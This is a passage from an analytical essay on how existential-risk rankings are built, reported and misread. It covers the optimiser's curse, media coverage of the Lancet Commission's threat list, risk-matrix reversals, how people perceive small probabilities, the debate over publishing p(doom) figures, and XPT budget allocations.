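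Errors that affect hazards separately don't cancel, and ranking makes them worse. The hazard that estimators have overrated most tends to rise to the top, which statisticians call the optimiser's curse. If ten hazards are equally dangerous, and the error in each estimate is independent and typically a factor of ten in either direction, the hazard at the top of the list will usually look about 30 times as dangerous as it is. The effect is strongest for hazards with the least evidence, since their errors are largest. It can push a poorly understood hazard to the bottom as easily as to the top, but readers pay more attention to the top.

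When a hazard's estimate comes from a model, an analyst can use Ord and colleagues' formula to add the chance of a serious flaw as one more random assumption.

None of these methods covers a hazard that nobody listed. The Lancet Commission left out mirror life, so no change to its weights, panels or averages could have given mirror life a rank. If an unlisted hazard belonged in first place, every listed hazard would be ranked one place too high. The listed hazards could still be in the right order under every combination of assumptions, so the ranking would appear stable despite the omission.

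## How rankings are reported and read

Two days after the Lancet Commission presented its findings, the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. published *AI Leads List Of Threats To End Humanity By 2100* (McIntyre, 2026). The headline put AI first, but the text put climate change, armed conflict and pandemics at the top of the list. Obesity came first by the commission's measure of avoidable harm.

| Threat in first place | What probably suggested it | Problem |
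|---|---|---|
| AI | The commission drew a pyramid with AI in the top tier | AI shares that tier with nuclear war, and the tier is for extinction risks, whatever their avoidable burden |
| Climate change, armed conflict and pandemics | These are the threats people expect to see | Climate change has an avoidable burden of 1.89 billion DALYs, less than a tenth of obesity's |
| Obesity | It has the largest avoidable burden, 23.1 billion DALYs | It could not cause extinction |

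The origin of the second answer is the least certain. CSIS had called pandemics, climate and conflicts the "familiar big three" in its summary of the interview with Christopher Murray, and similar wording elsewhere may have led McIntyre to assume the familiar threats were the largest. McIntyre also introduced all 17 as threats that could end humanity, although the commission thought only two of them could.

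Other journalists chose different parts of the same report. Век's *Ожирение, ИИ и ядерный конфликт* (2026), in a Russian newspaper, put obesity first in its headline, followed by AI and nuclear conflict. Коммерсантъ's *The Lancet* (2026), in another Russian newspaper, had a headline saying that AI could destroy humanity by 2100. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) did not mention the low likelihood of both dangers until the line below the headline. Dockrill did not say that the list of the other 15 threats was alphabetical, so a hasty reader could conclude that air pollution was the worst of them.

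The commission made some of these readings easier. At the launch, according to Anderson, Natalia Kanem spoke of a "non-zero risk of human extinction", which could describe either the superforecasters' 0.4% estimate for AI or a chance of one in a billion. Kanem also explained that obesity and nuclear war were on the same list because the definition of a threat was "deliberately inclusive", but readers can't tell that from the list alone.

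### Five ways to publish the same estimates

An organiser can publish one set of estimates in several formats, and each encourages different mistakes.

| Format | What readers learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered list | The order | Ties and the size of the gaps |
| Tiers | Which hazards are roughly alike | Differences within a tier |
| Ranges on a logarithmic scale | How far the estimates spread and overlap | How large a distance on the chart really is |
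| Table of rank probabilities | How firm the order is | How likely any of the disasters is |
| Likelihood and impact matrix | Probability and harm together | That some pairs may be in the wrong order |

A numbered list shows the order of the risks but not the gaps between their probabilities. On the superforecasters' list of catastrophes by 2100, natural pathogens rank third at 1% and engineered pathogens fourth at 0.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On their extinction list, AI ranks first, with five times the probability of nuclear war, which ranks second.

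Tiers avoid false precision within a group but create it at the boundaries. If an organiser sorted the extinction list into tiers that each cover a factor of ten, AI, at 0.38%, would be alone in the tier from 0.1% to 1%, and nuclear war would be in the tier below. Engineered pathogens, at 0.01%, would be exactly on the next boundary, so rounding could put them in the same tier as either nuclear war or asteroids.

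On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 0.01% is as far from 0.1% as 1% is from 10%. Small risks are hard to show on any other scale. The superforecasters' estimates of extinction by AI and by nuclear war would be 0.3 millimetres apart on a ten-centimetre linear scale from 0 to 100%, but more than a centimetre apart on a logarithmic scale of the same width from 0.0001% to 100%. However, a logarithmic scale cannot show zero, which several XPT participants answered. An organiser has to leave those answers out or change the scale near the bottom.

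Rank probabilities are the most direct way to show how certain a ranking is, but they don't measure the size of the risks. If every forecast in the XPT had been a thousand times lower, AI would have ranked first just as often. A table of rank probabilities therefore also needs to show the estimated probability of each risk.

### How a matrix can reverse two risks

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of harm along the other. Each cell has a rating, often a colour from green to red, and organisations use the ratings to decide which risks to treat first. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that such a grid can rate the smaller of two risks higher, where a risk's size is its likelihood multiplied by its harm.

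The invented example below uses bands that each cover a factor of ten.

| | Hazard E | Hazard F |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Likelihood band | 1% to 10% | 0.1% to 1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 110 million | 900 million |
| Harm band | 100 million to 1 billion | 100 million to 1 billion |
| Rating | Higher | Lower |
| Expected deaths | 1.2 million | 8.1 million |

E gets a higher rating than F, even though F's expected death toll is nearly seven times as large. E's likelihood is just above the line between two bands, and F's is just below it. F would kill eight times as many people, but both risks fall in the same harm band, so that difference doesn't affect their ratings.

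Redrawing the bands can't remove the problem, because risks of equal size form a curve across the grid and straight-sided cells can't follow it. For example, two neighbouring cells may cover the same range of severity, with the higher-probability cell rated higher. A hazard just inside the higher-rated cell, at the lowest severity in that range, is then a smaller risk than a hazard just inside the lower-rated cell at the highest severity. The same can happen between neighbouring cells that differ in severity. Designers can prevent the worst reversals by putting yellow cells between red and green ones, but reversals can still occur where yellow and green cells touch.

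The matrix does worst when likelihood falls as harm rises. The blog Eight to Late (2009), which works through Cox's proof, explains that ranking at random can then beat the matrix. Take a two-by-two grid with both quantities running from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5. A hazard above 0.5 on only one quantity is rated medium, and a hazard above 0.5 on neither is rated low. Suppose likelihood and harm always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.7 and a harm of 0.05 is rated medium, although its risk is only 0.035. One with 0.375 for each is rated low, although its risk is 0.14. Every medium-rated hazard in this example is a smaller risk than every low-rated one, so the matrix gets all those comparisons wrong, while a coin toss would get about half right.

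Lists of existential risks probably have some of this pattern, since disasters that would kill nearly everyone are generally less probable than those that would kill a few million. The pattern may matter less in practice than in theory. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested Cox's concern on the risks of infection from blood transfusions, where more common infections tend to do less harm. They confirmed that the errors occur but found that their practical scope was limited, and thought a matrix could still help people discuss which risks are high and which are low.

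For extinction, ties are the bigger problem. If the likelihood bands in the example put everything under 0.1% in a single bottom band, the superforecasters' estimates for nuclear war, engineered pathogens, natural pathogens and other natural causes would all get the same rating, even though the largest estimate is about 41 times the smallest.

### How people read small numbers and ranges

Even a well-designed table can fail if readers don't grasp how much its probabilities differ. In experiments published in 2001, Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman told participants the yearly chance that a chemical plant would cause a deadly accident. Some read 1 in 100,000, others 1 in a million and others 1 in 10 million. The groups judged the plant about equally risky, although the largest figure was a hundred times the smallest. People began to notice such differences only when the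 researchers added detailed comparisons with more familiar risks. The superforecasters' figure for extinction by AI is about 90 times their figure for asteroids and similar causes, so many readers might also see those two risks as about equal.

The format of a number can also reverse a reader's ranking. In a 1997 study by Kimihiko Yamagishi, students rated a cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice the first. They seem to have paid more attention to the number of deaths than to the size of the group. A table of existential risks that gives AI as a percentage and asteroids as "1 in 23,000" could lead readers to make the same mistake, so it should use one format throughout.

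Readers can also misinterpret probabilities expressed in words. David Budescu and colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assigns a numerical range to terms such as "very unlikely". Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but the gap was smaller when the range appeared beside the term. Much of the coverage of the commission used the phrase "low likelihood", which readers could therefore take to mean a probability far higher than 0.4%.

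Organisers sometimes leave out ranges for fear of losing readers' trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether ranges reduce trust in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers who saw a numerical range around a figure recognised that it was uncertain but trusted it only slightly less. Vague verbal warnings reduced trust more. Most of the facts in these experiments were ordinary statistics such as unemployment, so it is unclear whether trust would hold up as well for the XPT's forecasts of extinction by AI, where the middle 90% of the non-zero answers ran from about one in a million to 37%.

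Readers also interpret ranges differently. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found in 2015 that some people treat every value in a range as equally likely, while others expect the truth to be near the middle. Printing a best estimate inside the range led more people to expect the truth to be near the middle.

### What to print beside a number

Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to be more critical of the figures they repeat and to make clear how much confidence an estimate deserves, which is separate from the probability itself. The superforecasters gave similar probabilities to non-anthropogenic causes (0.0043%) and engineered pathogens (0.01%), but astronomers' records support much of the first estimate, while the second came from a survey that participants answered without debate. The IPCC already makes this distinction by rating its confidence in a finding from very low to very high,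 based on the quality and agreement of the evidence.

In their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that much research on existential risk combines the study of extinction with a moral outlook that few people share, one that gives enormous weight to a technologically advanced future. They asked researchers to disclose these moral assumptions and to let a wider range of people judge the risks. Disclosure would help readers compare lists such as Ord's and the Lancet Commission's, which count different kinds of loss.

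Widening the panel works less well for estimating the probabilities themselves. When the XPT's organisers surveyed the public, the answers differed by a factor of 600,000 depending on how the organisers asked the question. But the public has as good a claim as any forecaster to decide which outcomes matter, so organisers could ask a broad panel to do that before asking a specialist panel for probabilities.

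In more recent advice for journalists, *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) argued that a forecast needs a clearly defined event, that a date is a further claim that needs its own evidence, and that forecasters should state their assumptions and which observations would change their minds.

Two errors from September 2026 show how easily a forecast's event or date can be misreported. Anderson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, citing the same news story, reported this as a 25% chance of human extinction. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gave the deadline as 2030, about six years too early.

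The date a forecast was made matters as well as the date it refers to. AIRO's median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6% when the dashboard opened. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gave it as less than 5%. Both figures could have been correct when they were reported, because the dashboard changes as its models revise their forecasts.

The table lists these proposals as a checklist, applied to the XPT's estimate for AI. It uses Grilo's figures for all participants because only these allow a rank probability to be calculated. A median yearly risk of 0.0129% comes to about 1% by 2100.

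| What to state | The XPT's estimate for AI |
|---|---|
| Outcome | AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000 |
| Deadline | 2100 |
| Date of the forecasts | October 2022 |
| Panel | 156 superforecasters and experts, leaving out seven who answered zero |
| Aggregation rule | Median |
| Spread | Middle 90% of answers from about one in a million to 37% |
| Rank probability | First of three hazards in about 64% of random draws |
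| Hazards not compared | Pathogens, climate change and others |
| Confidence | Low, with no past cases and no accepted model |
| Moral assumptions | Counts extinction only, and ignores futures in which people survive without control of their own affairs |
| What would change it | Artificial general intelligence by 2070, which raised the superforecasters' median more than fourfold |

A conventional list would shrink all this to "1. AI: 1%". A fuller line could read:

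In October 2022, the median forecast among 156 superforecasters and experts was about a 1% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The middle 90% of answers ranged from one in a million to 37%. AI ranks first of three hazards in about 64% of random draws from their forecasts. The confidence rating is low.

A published table would also need a note on how its makers calculated the 64%. Few newspapers would print the whole line, but an organiser can at least put the outcome and deadline in the same phrase as the percentage, where an editor is less likely to cut them.

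### The case against publishing numbers

Some critics reject such figures however they are labelled. Hubinger's post set off a dispute about p(doom), shorthand for someone's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Shendruk called it "a hunch with a percent sign". She argued that people trust the number because of the speaker's reputation, and that averaging many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. She made the same criticism of the XPT, where the highest group median for extinction by AI was 4.75%, from general experts on existential risk. In her view, repeating the survey would only produce newer hunches.

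Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, added that stating a probability implies expertise, but no field has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, extended the complaint to models and charts, which he said give forecasters an "illusory objectivity". His example was the computer simulation behind *The Limits to Growth*, which lent scientific weight to the 1970s fear that population growth would exhaust the planet.

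Valentine (2026) argued in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that experts' probabilities might mislead ordinary readers even when nobody intends it. Most probabilities these readers meet, such as the chance of rain or the odds of surviving an operation, come from an established method, so they assume that an expert's figure does too. Someone whose financial adviser gave their savings a 0.05% chance of being wiped out would be angry to learn that the adviser had guessed. Valentine did not test the argument with an experiment, but it is plausible, and it suggests that experts should label such figures with the word "guess" or "judgement".

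Harford suspected that estimates of p(doom) distract people from nuclear war, pandemics, financial collapse and other dangers, which concerned him more than the question of authority. He also doubted that accuracy alone would make the estimates useful. For example, a maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking what kind of machine would supply it. Even with perfect figures, the company could have failed to foresee laptops and games consoles.

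In September 2024, two years before these criticisms, Ezra Karger argued for publishing the forecasts. He told Rodriguez and Harris that people who debate policy already rely on forecasts without stating them. Members of Congress who hold a hearing on AI risk, for example, assume that the risk is large enough to deserve one. He argued that disagreements are easier to discuss when experts and accurate forecasters write down their probabilities, because others can then say that they are more or less worried and explain what they think the forecasters missed. He compared this reference set of probabilities to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s.

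The comparison only partly supports Karger's case, because economists can check inflation forecasts against prices every year. But his argument does not require the numbers to be accurate. He accepted that the experts and superforecasters "might both be wrong", and that policymakers find it hard to rely on an unexplained number from strangers. The critics object mainly to readers mistaking a guess for a measurement. Both sides could be right if written estimates help readers who know where they came from but mislead others.

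Experts who refuse to give a number can still rank hazards, but their rankings are hard to interpret. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) reported that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considers any estimate of p(doom) a wild guess but also thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A critic can ask LeCun for his reasons, but can't tell from this comparison whether he means half as likely or a thousandth as likely. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gave 10–20% and called such estimates wild guesses in the same month.

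Much of the criticism applies better to a single p(doom) than to a ranking. A ranking that includes nuclear war and pandemics reminds readers of the dangers that Harford feared people would forget. But a ranking also makes estimates seem authoritative, because an order from first to last looks like the result of measurement.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took a narrower position in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They objected to using forecasts in public policy, where a government has to justify its decisions to people who may not share the forecaster's assumptions. They did not object to forecasting as an academic activity or as a help to private companies. A forecaster can try to persuade sceptics with past cases, a deductive argument or personal judgement, although for AI there is no suitable set of past cases. On this view the XPT was worth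 running, but a minister should not cite its 3% as grounds for a law. However, ministers must still decide how much to spend on AI and nuclear risk, and any division of the money reflects some view of how the two risks compare.

### Why the likeliest disaster need not get the most money

In surveys before and after the tournament, the XPT's organisers asked participants to divide three budgets among the hazards: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. Hadshar reported that both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share on every question in both surveys, except that in the closing survey superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear war and the second largest to AI.

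At first sight the superforecasters were inconsistent, since they gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and AI only 2.13%. But the benefit of extra money depends on more than the probability:

benefit of an extra dollar = probability × harm × share of the risk that the dollar removes

If an AI catastrophe and a nuclear catastrophe would do equal harm, the next dollar should go to reducing AI risk whenever it would remove more than 1.9 times as large a share of that risk as it would of nuclear risk. That could easily be true if governments have already paid for the cheapest ways of preventing nuclear war and have barely started on AI. It would be false if nobody knew how to make AI safer, because spending would then not reduce the AI risk, however large it was.

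Hadshar's suggested explanation was roughly that the $10,000 and the 100 researchers would add to existing efforts, and forecasters may have thought AI underfunded. The $50 billion had to cover everything from the beginning, so forecasters had more reason to allocate money to a hazard that already receives a lot of it in the real world. AI's percentage share was also smallest on the $50 billion question, among both groups and in both surveys.

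The wording of the questions may also explain the difference. The question about $10,000 concerned "X-risk avoidance" (X-risk means existential risk), while the one about $50 billion concerned "catastrophic risk avoidance". The superforecasters ranked AI first for extinction and nuclear war first for catastrophe, so some of them may have answered according to the outcome named in each question. Wording can't fully explain the difference, because before the tournament the same group had also given AI the largest share of the $50 billion. To separate the two explanations, the organisers would have to ask about an extra $10,000 and a fresh $50 billion for the same outcome.
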